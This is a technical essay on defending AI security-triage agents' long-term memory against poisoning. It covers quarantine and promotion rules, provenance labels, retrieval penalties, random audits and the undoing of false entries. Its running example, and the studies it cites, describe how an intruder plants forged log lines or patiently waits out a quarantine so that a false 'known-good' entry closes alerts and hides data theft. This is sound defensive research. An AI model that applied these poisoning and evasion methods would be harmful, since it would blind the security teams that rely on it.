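An entry also mustn't be able to promote itself. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), which describes an assistant for phones, includes a rule that content can't raise its own trust level. Without such a rule, an entry might be promoted because its own log line included a claim that the security team had approved the backups. Revoking an entry should require less authority than promoting one, because a wrong revocation only leads to some extra reviews. Microsoft does the opposite in the rules for its phishing agent.

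Other systems promote entries much more easily. In *CALM* (2026), an active memory becomes "stable" once it has two pieces of evidence or a confidence of 0.80. In *FilingLoop* (2026), which covers agents that review company filings, revised instructions are checked for format and content, then used in the next batch of tasks. Their effect can be seen only in the results of those tasks. Testing entries through use is reasonable if later tasks reveal mistakes, but a false known-good entry keeps its mistakes from being noticed, so it has to be tested before it is promoted.

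### Replay and trial models

The system can test a quarantined entry by applying it to every confirmed attack on record and listing the ones it would have closed, since a verdict on an old alert has no side effects. *SpatialCraft* (2026) describes a similar test for agents that solve spatial problems. The agent receives a revised instruction at decision points from earlier tasks and chooses an action without carrying it out. A judge model compares this action with the original one and scores it 1 if it is better, −1 if it is worse and 0 for a tie. The system adopts the best revision if its average score is above zero.

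A single hidden attack should be enough to stop an entry from being promoted to known-good, so an average score is the wrong criterion. If the backup entry correctly closed 40 alerts and hid one theft, it would still score (40 − 1)/41, or about 0.95.

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, measure benefit and harm separately. Their system writes each lesson as a hypothesis with four parts: when it applies, what it changes, what effect it should have and how to check that effect. The agent uses the lesson temporarily, and the system makes it permanent only if

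- the average improvement on cases where it should help is at least η,
- the share of failures on cases designed to break it is at most δ, and
- the average damage on cases that the agent already solves is at most β.

If a useful lesson fails only on cases that the system can separate from the rest of the lesson's range, the system narrows the lesson once, tests it again, and rejects it if it still fails. On benchmarks of long-term memory and of web, app and tool-use tasks, 3.6% of the lessons that became permanent were harmful. That is a good result for ordinary tasks, but the method needs a reliable way to check whether the agent succeeded. A triage system can check this reliably only for alerts whose true cause somebody has established. For known-good entries, a team should also set δ and β to zero wherever the test case is an attack.

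In 2008, security researchers Nelson, Barreno and colleagues described a similar trial in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They trained a small spam filter with and without each new message and discarded the message if it made the filter much worse. They assumed that an attacker can send mail the filter will learn from, and can choose the text of that mail but not its headers. The filter always learns these messages as spam, so the attacker fills them with ordinary words to make the filter block legitimate mail.

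For each new message, the team drew 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random, five times. An attack message containing a whole dictionary reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter recognised by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced that number by at most 4.4. A simple cutoff therefore caught every dictionary attack and wrongly flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. But the test failed against attack messages aimed at one future email, such as a competitor's bid, because that email wasn't in the validation set.

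A false known-good entry has the same advantage, since the theft it would help hide hasn't happened yet. Replaying past attacks against the entry is only a rough check. If the entry would hide 5% of all the attacks a company might face, and the company has a fair sample of 20 confirmed attacks on record, replay will miss the problem 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

The backup entry passes the replay test easily if nobody has been caught stealing data this way. So the team should also invent attacks, as Tang and colleagues do with their cases designed to break a lesson. It could copy the record of a genuine transfer three times and change one detail in each copy: the program is unsigned, the data go to another customer's account, or the transfer is 60 GB larger than the backup controller scheduled. The original entry closes all three cases, but it closes none once the team adds the missing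 conditions. The team wrote the new version to fit these cases, so the final test should use new ones, as Tang and colleagues also require in their mathematical analysis.

### Later reviews and conflicting entries

While the backup entry is in quarantine, the system records the verdict the entry would have led to for each matching alert and compares it with the reviewer's. One review that finds an attack is enough to reject the entry. Agreement between the verdicts is much weaker evidence that the entry is sound, especially if the reviewer saw the predicted verdict before deciding.

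The entry also mustn't generate its own support through the classifier's case summaries. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* describes the sensible precaution of tagging everything the system recalls from memory so that it can't return as new evidence.

The search for contradictions compares the candidate with existing entries. Li and colleagues apply rules in a fixed order to records about the same property of the same thing, such as the destination of the nightly backup. A record fails if a newer one has already replaced it by the time it arrives, however trusted its source. Otherwise, the record from the source with more authority wins. If the sources have equal authority, the new record goes into quarantine until a user decides. In *CALM*, a new memory that strongly conflicts with an old one becomes active and displaces it. This suits an assistant whose user has moved house, but in a triage system it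 could let an intruder remove a correct entry by contradicting it.

Omissions are harder to find than contradictions. Suppose the store already holds a lesson that genuine backups carry the publisher's signature. The original backup entry doesn't contradict this lesson, but it leaves out the signature requirement, so it also covers unsigned transfers. *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026) describes a check that might catch this, in which a language model compares the old and new versions of an instruction and looks for rules that the new version deletes, weakens or contradicts without justification. The check only compares texts, so it can't replace the replay test.

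Li and colleagues also report a serious gap in their own checks. MemTX correctly rejects an outdated record that arrives after a correction, but if the agent tries again, MemTX starts from a fresh copy of the store that already includes the correction. The record no longer looks late, so MemTX judges it only by the authority of its source. With three of the five language models they tested, neither MemTX nor any of the eight systems they compared it with stopped these records. A quarantine therefore has to log what it rejected and why. Otherwise, an intruder whose entry is rejected can repeat the events that produced it until the classifier proposes it again.

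All nine systems also failed whenever an agent copied private information into a shared summary without recording where it came from. A forged log line could lose the record of its origin in the same way. MemTX still did better than its competitors overall. In 24 simulated refund cases, it was the only system that never took an irreversible action based on a wrong value, although its designers also built the test.

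### GovMem and the limits of automatic promotion

Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, tested whether a system can make the promotion decision itself. Their system, GovMem, labels each candidate "promote", "reject" or "needs review" in four steps:

1. It groups similar observations into one candidate and keeps the record of where each came from.
2. It estimates how much independent support the candidate has. Observations that share a prompt, a tool, earlier context or a triggering event don't count as separate votes.
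3. It searches for evidence against the claim and checks where the claim applies.
4. It combines these results into a decision.

In synthetic tests, 59.7% of the entries promoted by counting repetitions should not have been promoted. GovMem reduced this to 4.0% and still promoted 96% of the valid entries. But Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they designed these tests around the signals that GovMem uses.

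They also collected 120 candidates from 79 recorded agent runs and from reports in their own project, and had people label them. Sixty-seven were valid. The counts in the table are calculated from the rates they report.

| Promotion rule | Promoted | Promoted wrongly | Sent to review | Valid entries promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count repetitions | 120 | 53 | 0 | 67 |
| Check sources and scope | 105 | 39 | 5 | 66 |
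| GPT-5.5 as judge | 72 | 7 | 45 | 65 |
| Review every candidate without independent support | 61 | 2 | 59 | 59 |
| GovMem | 31 | 1 | 83 | 30 |

GovMem had a false promotion rate of 0.032, compared with 0.371 for the rule that checks only sources and scope. It achieved this mostly by sending 69% of the candidates to human reviewers, and rejected only six itself. A simpler rule, which sent every candidate that lacked independent support to reviewers, had almost the same false promotion rate (0.033), promoted nearly twice as many valid entries and needed fewer reviews. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that GovMem doesn't beat this rule. GovMem's additional records of scope and counterevidence might still help reviewers.

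On the 35 candidates that the team set aside for testing, GovMem's false promotion rate was 0.111 (95% interval 0 to 0.375), compared with 0.032 overall. Both figures come from the same mistake, which was one of nine promotions in the test set and one of 31 overall. There are too few data to establish whether the true rate is closer to 3% or 30%.

The results were far worse on recordings of coding agents from outside the project. Qi and colleagues picked 133 candidates for people to judge: 11 that had passed automatic verification, 72 that GovMem's rule had promoted but that looked suspicious, and 50 borderline cases. The reviewers found none safe to promote automatically. They rejected 114, including all 11 that had passed verification, and left 19 for further review. The apparent verification was often just standard output from testing software, or the agent's own account of what it had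 tried.

This result suggests that an automatic check can mistake routine output for evidence. A triage system might make the same mistake with a line reporting that a transfer "completed successfully", which would also appear after a theft. The result doesn't show that GovMem's promotions are always wrong, because Qi and colleagues chose candidates that were likely to cause trouble. They had prepared 35 tasks to test whether wrongly promoted entries lead to worse decisions later, but hadn't run them.

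GovMem's second step would help in the backup case. The intruder's 20 brochure transfers all come from one server under one program name, so the system shouldn't count them as 20 independent pieces of evidence. But the genuine backups also share a cause, so both entries would probably go to a person for review.

A human reviewer may not be reliable either. The two reviewers of the 133 candidates initially agreed on only 58.6% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.208. They mostly disagreed about whether to reject a candidate or review it further, and they never both approved one, so the disagreement mattered less for safety than one might expect from the low kappa. A triage team could leave an entry in quarantine whenever its reviewers disagree.

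### The patient attacker

An intruder who knows about the quarantine can behave well until it ends. Another 2008 method, which Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues described in *Casting out Demons*, shows how much this matters. To remove attacks from a network detector's training data, they divided 300 hours of real traffic into three-hour slices and trained a separate model of normal traffic on each. The models then voted on every packet in another 100 hours of traffic, and only packets that passed went into the final detector's training data.

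One of the two tested detectors found none of the attacks in the test data when it was trained on uncleaned traffic, because that traffic contained the same attacks. After training on cleaned traffic, it found all of them on all three servers, with false alarms on at most 0.34% of packets.

The method assumes that attacks are rare and that each one is concentrated in a short period, so that it contaminates only a few slices. Let V be the largest share of "abnormal" votes that a packet can receive and still stay in the data. If an attack has contaminated a share N of the models, only the remaining 1 − N will vote against it, so the vote removes it only if 1 − N > V. With V = 0.35, the vote removes an attack only if it has contaminated fewer than 65% of the models.

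Cretu and colleagues then simulated a patient attacker by putting the same attack packet into every slice and into the data for the final detector. Detection fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%, depending on the server.

The intruder in the backup case has an easier task because the brochure transfers are harmless, and reviewers correctly close every one during the 30 days of quarantine. The original entry also passes the replay against past attacks and contradicts nothing in the store, so the analyst who has to approve it sees a perfect record. Only testing the entry against invented attacks would show how much it covers, and if the team skips that test, the quarantine only delays the theft by a month.

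Waiting does help if new evidence might arrive from a source the intruder doesn't control. Suppose the company has a 10% chance each month of discovering the intruder in some other way, such as through a stolen password that turns up elsewhere. Over three months of quarantine, the chance of discovery would be 27%, but the backup reviews would take 60 hours, far longer than looking up the change ticket. A minimum time in quarantine is therefore reasonable, but an entry shouldn't become active just because that time has passed without incident.

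Cretu and colleagues also used evidence from elsewhere, by having sites exchange models of the abnormal traffic they had found. Each site then removed matching packets from its own data. This restored detection to 100% in tests where the attacker had poisoned one of three sites. The fast version took less than half a minute but roughly doubled or tripled the false alarms. A slower version avoided this increase but took between 11 and 33 minutes. The method depends on an attacker being unable to run the same attack against every site at once, which is plausible for a large group of companies.

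Other companies know nothing about this company's backups, although one might recognise a storage account from an earlier theft. The team can also create its own evidence by pausing the genuine backup for one night without announcing it. Any transfer that still appears under the backup program's name must then have another cause. A night without transfers would prove much less, because an intruder who watches the server closely might notice the pause and do nothing.

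### Reviewer overload and vendors' proposals

If a classifier proposes 20 entries a day, about 14 would need review at GovMem's rate of 69%. At 30 minutes each, that is almost seven hours of work a day, in addition to handling alerts. An hour of review is worthwhile for the backup entry because it could save 20 hours a month, but an entry that matches two alerts a month saves only one hour. Teams could therefore start with the entries that would save the most time. An intruder can move an entry up the review queue by causing more alerts, so its position shouldn't affect the decision to promote it.

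An intruder could also trigger so many proposals that reviewers start to approve them without looking closely. The safest response to a full queue is to leave unreviewed entries in quarantine. The company then saves less time than it hoped, but those entries can't close any alerts.

Automatic tests can reduce the work by rejecting bad candidates before anyone reads them. Cretu and colleagues proposed sending suspicious traffic to a "shadow" server, a closely monitored copy of the real one that shows whether a packet causes an attack. With the slower of two monitoring tools, the copy takes 44 times as long to handle a request, but so few packets go there that the average delay on one server would rise by only about 4%. A shadow server can detect only certain kinds of attack, though, and would probably miss a theft that uses the genuine backup program.

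Some developers want to do without human review. *Learning by Doing* (2026), which presents a product from the memory company Zep, reports that skills learned from strongly verified successes raised agents' pass rates by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points on three benchmarks. *PreAct* (2026) describes a similarly strict rule for agents that operate computers, under which the system stores a learned program only after rerunning it successfully from a clean state. Both approaches depend on a trustworthy test of success. Rerunning the backup entry can confirm that it closes the alert, but can't show whether the alert should have been closed.

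Two vendors have published quarantine proposals without measured results. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* recommends that customers check everything that enters an agent's memory, including tool outputs, messages from other agents and the agent's own summaries. It advises them to block clearly harmful inputs and send ambiguous ones to a queue for human review, together with the agent, session, time and source. It also suggests an alarm for unusually high rejection rates, which could reveal an intruder flooding the queue. The guidance relies heavily on Amazon's own products and doesn't specify what a reviewer should establish before releasing an entry.

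The security company Forcepoint proposes giving memories a risk score. According to Faizan, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, a memory with a high score should be rejected, quarantined, marked as untrusted or held until the user confirms it. The score rises by 30 points for a request to remember something, 30 for an unfamiliar company or contact, 40 for a conflict with an existing memory, and 20 for a change to a sensitive category such as vendor information. It also depends on the source's reputation. Faizan provides a simple demonstration program and describes it as a concept.

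Both proposals reserve quarantine for entries that look suspicious. The forged sentence about a second storage provider might get 50 points under Forcepoint's rules, 30 for the unfamiliar company and 20 for vendor information. But the original backup entry names a provider that the company already uses, contradicts nothing and contains no request to remember it. It would get 20 points at most, not counting any points for its source, and could go straight into active use. Known-good entries should therefore start in quarantine however low their risk scores are.

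## Limiting what an entry can do, and finding and removing bad ones

Even a careful quarantine will let some false entries through, and a true entry can become false when the company changes its systems. A defender can limit the harm a false entry does before anyone notices it, and keep the records needed to undo that harm.

### Keeping the source label when the text changes

Most of these limits depend on knowing where an entry came from. The system can disregard the forged line about a second storage provider when deciding whether to close an alert, but only if it still has a record that the line came from a field an outsider can fill. A summary can omit that record, and the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that checking the retrieved wording can't recover it.

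*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often summaries do this. The researchers built 350 pairs of customer-service histories. In one history of each pair, the user states a fact or a decision. In the other, the same statement comes only from a source that can't speak for the user, such as a third-party report or a tool's output. They ran the histories through seven methods of writing memories, each with seven language models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some memories gave the statement more authority than its source had. The other combination avoided this only because it stored none of the unauthorised statements.

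On average, the systems stored 26.0% of the unauthorised statements. They stored 17.8% of all the unauthorised statements with too much authority, which is about two thirds of those stored. When the researchers told the models to keep a particular statement, 67% of the stored versions had too much authority. This fell to 12% when they also told the models to record who said it, any uncertainty, and whether the user had agreed. That rate could still be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

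Keeping the label outside the text is safer. In another test by Zhan and colleagues, a model identified the message that supported each memory, and ordinary code turned that message's sender into a stored label. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to 0%, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%. A triage system could often skip the model's inference, because the log field it is reading is already known.

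Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, give a rule for claims with several sources. If a claim q rests on observations o₁, …, oₙ, then

authority(q) ≤ min(authority(o₁), …, authority(oₙ)),

unless the platform has recorded an approval for that user, target and type of action. The software checks only the platform's own records, so the words "confirmed by the user" in a memory change nothing. If a trusted tool reads outside data, its output also gets the lower label. This matters for logs, because the company's log server may be trustworthy while the user-agent field stored on it is not.

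The rule applies to each claim separately because nearly every alert contains a field that an outsider can fill. If one such field lowered the label of the whole summary, almost every summary would be labeled untrusted and the labels would be useless.

In Xu and colleagues' tests with memories written by Qwen2.5 14B, attacks succeeded in 93.3% of the synthetic cases without a defence and in none with the rule. In one web test, a content filter let 30% of the attacks through and blocked every legitimate action. Checking for provenance after an ordinary summary also failed, because the summary no longer included the source. The rule's zero is less impressive than it looks, because the rule forbids any high-risk action that rests on outside content and the researchers assumed that the labels were correct.

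Some designs extend the label to everything derived from an entry. *MemLineage* (2026) signs each entry and records its parents, so that distrust passes to its descendants. Lin and colleagues say the guarantee holds only if the recorded link to the parent stays above an attribution threshold, so distrust could fail to reach an entry that its parent influenced only weakly. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* lets a claim gain authority only if several independent trusted parties support it or the user approves the specific action. Its checks on a formal model found no violation in 3,270 reachable states, but the model could reach one when the researcher turned off the labelling of entries as they are written.

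These designs mainly protect actions such as payments and password changes. Closing an alert only changes a status field, so a developer could easily classify it as low-risk. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* explicitly excludes attacks that bias an answer without causing a consequential action. In triage, an intruder needs only a biased answer, so the system should guard the verdict "harmless" as strictly as a payment.

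### Giving untrusted entries less weight at retrieval

Once entries are labeled, the system can subtract a penalty from the retrieval score of untrusted ones. Suppose the forged entry has a similarity of 0.95 to tonight's alert because the intruder chose the program name that appears in both, and a correct lesson about signatures has a similarity of 0.70. The penalty must then exceed 0.25 for the correct lesson to rank first.

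The same penalty would push down true reports from outside, such as a storage provider's warning about a hijacked account. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Karunanidhi in which stronger penalties restored accuracy against plain false statements but could also exclude legitimate evidence from untrusted sources. A triage system can partly avoid this by applying the penalty only to entries that support closing an alert.

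A penalty also changes only the order of the entries. If the store contains nothing better, the forged entry still comes first, so the system needs a cutoff as well.

### A trust score that failed in both directions

A system can also have a model rate how far to trust each entry. Sunil and colleagues, who repeated the MINJA attack on a health-records agent, tested this defence against 101 attack queries. The defence gave each candidate entry a trust score from 0 to 1, based on whether the agent's code was safe, addressed the question and produced the right answer, and on searches for known attack phrases. The system stored high-scoring candidates, lowered their scores as they aged, and excluded low-scoring entries at retrieval. The same model ran the agent and rated the entries.

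With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidates that reached it, with scores between 0 and 0.4, so no entries, true or false, got into the memory. Only two attack queries led to a recorded rejection at this stage, so most of the 23 candidates apparently came from ordinary follow-up questions.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the defence accepted 82 of 151 candidate entries, including 54 attacks, and gave all 82 the highest possible score, 1.0. If each attack query produced at most one candidate, at least 22 of the 69 rejected entries were harmless, so this version probably blocked too many harmless entries and too few attacks. Lowering the scores with age and filtering at retrieval then removed none of the 54 attacks, because they had started with the highest score.

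These results come from two older models and one kind of attack, and a newer model might do much better. But the defence had advantages a real one would lack. It could compare answers with the correct ones in the dataset, and its keyword list included a word that all 54 accepted attacks contained. Sunil and colleagues conclude that the score measured the model's confidence rather than the entry's safety. A source label avoids this problem because persuasive text can't change it.

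### Evidence, but not a verdict

Microsoft and Datadog both describe their systems' memories as evidence for the model to weigh. This is a sensible aim, but instructing the model to treat them that way may not achieve it.

Liu and Ding (2026), in *What to Admit and How to Present*, tested this on assistants whose memories led them to flatter users or bring up irrelevant personal details. In one task, a stored claim contradicted evidence the model had been given. The claim misled the model in 91.7% of cases when the system inserted memories unchanged, and in 82–83% when it grouped them under headings that explained how to use them. The model never made this error with the memory off. These results involved no attacker and came from one model with its reasoning mode disabled, so the exact rates may not apply to triage. Still, a model doing triage could easily trust an entry saying that the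 backups are fine over the evidence of a missing signature.

Liu and Ding use a model only to describe each retrieved memory. The model records attributes such as whether the memory is a preference or a factual claim, whom it concerns, how well supported it is and whether it is current. Fixed code then uses these attributes to decide how the memory may be used or to remove it from the prompt. When the attributes leave doubt, the code keeps current preferences and drops unverified factual claims. A triage system could similarly keep doubtful warnings and drop doubtful entries that mark something as known to be good.

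Across four tasks with 300 cases each, the average failure rate fell from 46.2% to 39.5% when the model judged whole memories, and to 37.4% when it first split them into smaller claims. Most of the gain came from objective questions whose answers a stored preference might distort, where the failure rate fell from 45.2% to 23.7% and 20.4%, respectively. However, the assistants more often failed to use a preference they should have used (20.0–22.3%, up from 14.7%), and the version that split memories missed the targets Liu and Ding had set in advance. Both versions still failed in 84–85% of cases where a stored claim contradicted the evidence.

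Removing a memory seems to work better than annotating it. In a separate test, the system failed in 42.5% of cases when it kept all memories in the prompt with notes on their likely influence and told the model to acknowledge them without adopting them. Failures fell to 25.0% when the system removed the memories with low scores and changed nothing else.

An attacker could still try to influence the attributes, for instance by wording a false statement like a verified fact. The source attribute should therefore come from the platform. A triage system could combine this with the approach of Xu and colleagues, in which riskier actions require more authority:

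| What the entry does | Source it needs |
|---|---|
| Suggests something to check | Any |
| Raises an alert's priority | Any |
| Supports a "harmless" verdict that also has fresh evidence | An analyst or a protected company record |
| Closes an alert without fresh evidence | Nothing is sufficient |

Under these rules, the backup entry becomes an instruction to look up the change ticket, the scheduled size and the destination account. If the entry is false, the lookup fails and the alert stays open. The code must specify which systems to check, because otherwise an intruder could write an entry that sends the classifier to a system the intruder controls.

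### Serious alerts, quantities and expiry dates

Some alerts are too important for any entry to close. If a review costs $20 and wrongly closing an alert could cost $20 million, it would take about three million clean cases to justify suppression, more than any company will collect. The simplest solution is a fixed list of alerts that known-good entries can't affect, such as those about disabled logging, new administrator accounts or servers with customer data. The detection rule and the company's inventory should determine whether an alert is on the list, since an intruder may be able to influence the alert's text.

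An entry can also have a limit on how much it allows. Xu and colleagues suggest that an approval can carry an expiry date, a maximum amount or a range of permitted values. If the company expects 40 backup alerts a month, it could let the entry apply to at most 45 alerts a month, each for a transfer of up to 110 GB. An intruder would then have about five unreviewed transfers a month, which is enough to steal a 60 GB database but not to copy new data every night.

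An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last. If entries expire after 90 days, a false backup entry can affect about 120 alerts instead of 480 a year. If each renewal takes an analyst half an hour, four renewals take two hours a year, while the entry could save 240 hours of reviews.

The renewal has to depend on new evidence, such as a current contract with the storage provider and a valid change ticket. Frequent use is a bad reason to keep an entry. Lin and colleagues warn that retention rules based on how often or how recently the system used an entry can preserve an attacker's entries and discard legitimate ones. In the backup case, the intruder could keep the entry in use by starting one small transfer every night.

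### What defences cost when nobody attacks

Most alerts and memories have nothing to do with an attack on the store, so a defence that interferes with ordinary work could do more harm than it prevents. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured how four defences affected an assistant that answers questions about long conversations. Bhowmik ran 255 questions three times for each defence, without any attacks. The table compares the assistant's results with each defence to its results without one.

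| Defence | When it acts | Share of its decisions that withheld something | Extra tokens | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for suspicious phrases | Before storage | 0% | 0% | +0.7 |
| Provenance check | Before storage | 0% | 0% | +0.8 |
| Model looks for anomalies | Before storage | 0.4% | 1.5% | +4.7 |
| Model judges each retrieved memory | At retrieval | 2.2% | 3.0% | +0.6 |
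| All four | Both | 0.4% before storage, 1.3% at retrieval | 4.5% | +4.7 |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes, and they largely determine its running cost, so using 4.5% more adds little expense. None of the defences detectably reduced accuracy, although the study was too small to rule out a loss of one or two points. The gains of 4.7 points probably don't mean much, because blocking one message changed which memories the assistant formed afterwards, and even the provenance check, which never blocked anything, shifted accuracy on one conversation by nine points.

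The average accuracy doesn't show how often the retrieval filter removed useful memories. The filter wrongly rejected 2.2% of the retrieved memories, but because ten were retrieved for each question, this affected 14.9% of the questions. A reviewer examined 50 of the rejections and found that the content justified only two. Twenty-six of the other 48 removed a memory relevant to the question, though only three of those turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The filter had access to neither the question nor the message the memory came from, and Bhowmik suggests giving it both.

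In a triage system, the harm from wrongly withholding an entry depends on which entry it is. If the filter withholds the true backup entry from 15% of 40 monthly alerts, analysts do about six unnecessary reviews, or three hours of work, each month. If it withholds a lesson that genuine backups carry a signature, the classifier may miss a theft. Filters should therefore be much more reluctant to withhold warnings than other entries.

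The zero for the provenance check is little evidence of how the check would perform in triage. It blocks anything that doesn't come from the user, and the conversations contained only material from the user. Most of what a triage classifier reads comes from logs, so the same check would block most of its input. Other defences can also reduce performance much more. Bhowmik cites a test in which a prompt-injection detector cut GPT-4o's success on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

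The accuracy lost to these defenses is hard to measure correctly. An earlier version of Bhowmik's study reported that the retrieval filter lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, but the tests with and without the filter used different language models. The change of model caused about two thirds of the reported loss.

### Auditing closed alerts at random

The company can also look for false entries by sending a random share of the closed alerts to analysts. This supplies some of the labels that a closed alert otherwise never gets. If the company audits a share s of the alerts and m of them come from attacks, the chance of catching at least one attack is

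1 − (1 − s)^m.

With a 2% sample and 50 attack events, that is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A single event has a 2% chance.

| Attack events under the entry | 2% audited | 5% audited | 20% audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 10% | 23% | 67% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% | 89% |
| 50 | 64% | 92% | over 99% |
| 150 | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |

Auditing is therefore good at finding attacks that need many events, such as password guessing, repeated scans or a theft spread over months. If an intruder steals something every night, a 2% audit takes 50 nights on average to catch a theft. Auditing is very unlikely to catch an intruder who uses the entry once to copy the customer database, and it can't expose harmless preparation such as the brochure transfers.

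The formula assumes analysts recognise every attack. If they recognise only 60%, the chance of catching at least one of 50 events falls from 64% to 45%. They will probably do better if they can't see that a memory entry closed the alert. The selection should also be unpredictable and happen after the event, so that an intruder can't avoid it.

For the backup entry, a 2% audit means less than one review a month, which takes very little reviewer time but provides little evidence about that entry. After a year with ten clean audits, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of about 30% on the attack rate. A company that closes 16,000 alerts would audit 320 of them, and if all were clean, the upper bound across all entries would be about 0.9%. That average could hide one very bad entry, so it makes sense to audit every entry at least occasionally, with higher rates for new entries and those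 where a mistake would do serious harm.

A low sampling rate is more useful than the table suggests if the company properly investigates each theft it finds. Auditors who catch one theft can trace it to the entry that hid it, and then use that entry to find the other 49.

### Why deleting the entry isn't enough

Suppose the false backup entry became active on 1 March, and an audit on 31 May happens to catch a theft. By then, the entry has caused about 120 alerts to be closed. Three of them were thefts, all in May. The analyst corrects the audited case and deletes the entry.

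The next night, the intruder tries again. The classifier no longer finds the entry, but it looks up the past 30 days of cases, as Elastic's system does, and finds that 39 of 40 were labeled harmless. Two of those 39 were thefts that nobody has reviewed. The classifier may close the new alert because of this history. It may also propose the same known-good entry again, because more than a hundred cases still appear to support it.

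The company therefore has to undo the entry's effects as well:

1. Revoke the entry but keep a record of it.
2. Find every closed case that relied on it, and every summary, lesson or baseline derived from it or from those cases.
3. Review the events it suppressed.
4. Exclude the affected cases from future evidence until someone has reviewed them, then correct their labels.
5. Test whether the classifier still closes the attack that exposed the entry.

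Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends parts of this. Its memory service marks outdated entries "INVALID" instead of deleting them, which leaves a trail for investigators, according to *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation*. AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* recommends a history that allows additions but no changes, and a check for tampering whenever an agent reads its memory. The check wouldn't detect the backup entry, because nobody altered it after the classifier stored it.

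### Finding everything that relied on the entry

To find the affected cases, the company needs a record of which entries the system retrieved for each verdict or, for a suppression rule, a log of every alert the rule closed. Without these, it can only search for alerts that match the entry's conditions, and it may miss cases in which a loosely similar lesson influenced the model.

Removing a harmful entry can leave behind other harmful entries derived from it. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Shang and colleagues in which an agent repeatedly turned its experience into new skills. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing all their descendants as well recovered more, but not all of it, even though the researchers knew exactly which skills were descendants.

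AWS advises developers to flag every entry that an agent wrote during the affected session and to notify other agents that may have read those entries. This is a good first response, but it would miss a summary that the classifier wrote in April from cases it closed in March because of the bad entry. Developers therefore also need links between entries across sessions.

The safest way to record such links is to count everything the model could see when it wrote an entry as a source, but deleting one source can then remove many entries. LinEra, another system in the survey by Lin and colleagues, records sources this way and makes all recorded descendants of a deleted source unreadable. When the system summarised whole conversations, deleting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the derived memories. When it summarised four messages at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8%. The score for answering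 questions from the remaining memories fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-conversation summaries and from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-message summaries.

A triage system should therefore write each lesson from a few related alerts rather than a week's worth. Then the company can remove everything that depends on the backup entry without losing most of what the classifier has learned about other alerts. It could also suspend derived entries instead of erasing them, and restore those that turn out to have enough independent support.

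The investigators should also trace the entry back to its source. If it came from a forged log line, they need to find out which account or address wrote the line and whether other entries have the same origin.

### Reviewing the suppressed events

Reviewing the other 119 backup alerts by hand would take about 60 hours. The company could first compare each transfer with the backup controller's schedule and the storage provider's records, then send only the mismatches to an analyst. That would probably expose the other two thefts within a day. Correcting the cases won't recover the data, but the company would learn what was stolen and whom to notify.

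A company can review the alerts an entry suppressed only if the logs still exist. If an entry has been active for a year and the company keeps logs for 90 days, it can review only about a quarter of those alerts. A known-good entry should therefore expire well before the company deletes the logs from the day the entry was added.

Restoring a copy of the memory from before 1 March may be the best solution if nobody recorded the links, but the company would lose three months of correct lessons. An old copy can also bring back entries that analysts have since revoked, so Lin and colleagues require that later deletions and access changes still apply to a restored memory. Restoring the memory wouldn't reopen the alerts that the false entry closed, or correct the case history if that is kept outside the memory store.

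A triage team needs to recalculate baselines without the affected events and retrain any fine-tuned model on corrected data. The final test should check the classifier's verdict as well as whether a search still finds the entry, because the entry's content may survive in a summary or a cached plan. One benchmark in the survey by Lin and colleagues compares systems that deleted some information with systems that never held it. The team could similarly give the same attack to the repaired classifier and to a copy that never had the false entry or the cases derived from it, then compare their verdicts.

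### How far Microsoft's "Reject feedback" goes

When an administrator selects "Reject feedback" for a lesson, Microsoft's triage agent stops using it in future decisions. The lesson is marked "not in use" but remains available for audits. The feedback page lists who wrote the lesson, when, and for which alert.

However, Microsoft's documentation doesn't describe a way to list the later alerts that the lesson influenced, or any automatic review of past verdicts. The agent keeps an explanation of each verdict and a record of its workflow, so an administrator might be able to find some affected alerts by hand if the explanations mention the lesson. The documentation doesn't specify whether they do. Alerts for phishing emails that the agent wrongly closed stay marked as false positives until someone finds and reopens them.

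The old verdicts may do less damage here than in a system like Elastic's, because the agent's own verdicts don't automatically become lessons. The old verdicts could still mislead analysts who look up earlier incidents, or other tools that learn from them.

Administrators also have to reject lessons one at a time. If an intruder used an analyst's account to add 200 false lessons, and each took a minute to find and reject, the cleanup would take more than three hours. Removing the whole agent deletes all the feedback at once, including the correct lessons. It keeps the history of the incidents the agent has triaged, so the verdicts caused by the false lessons would remain.
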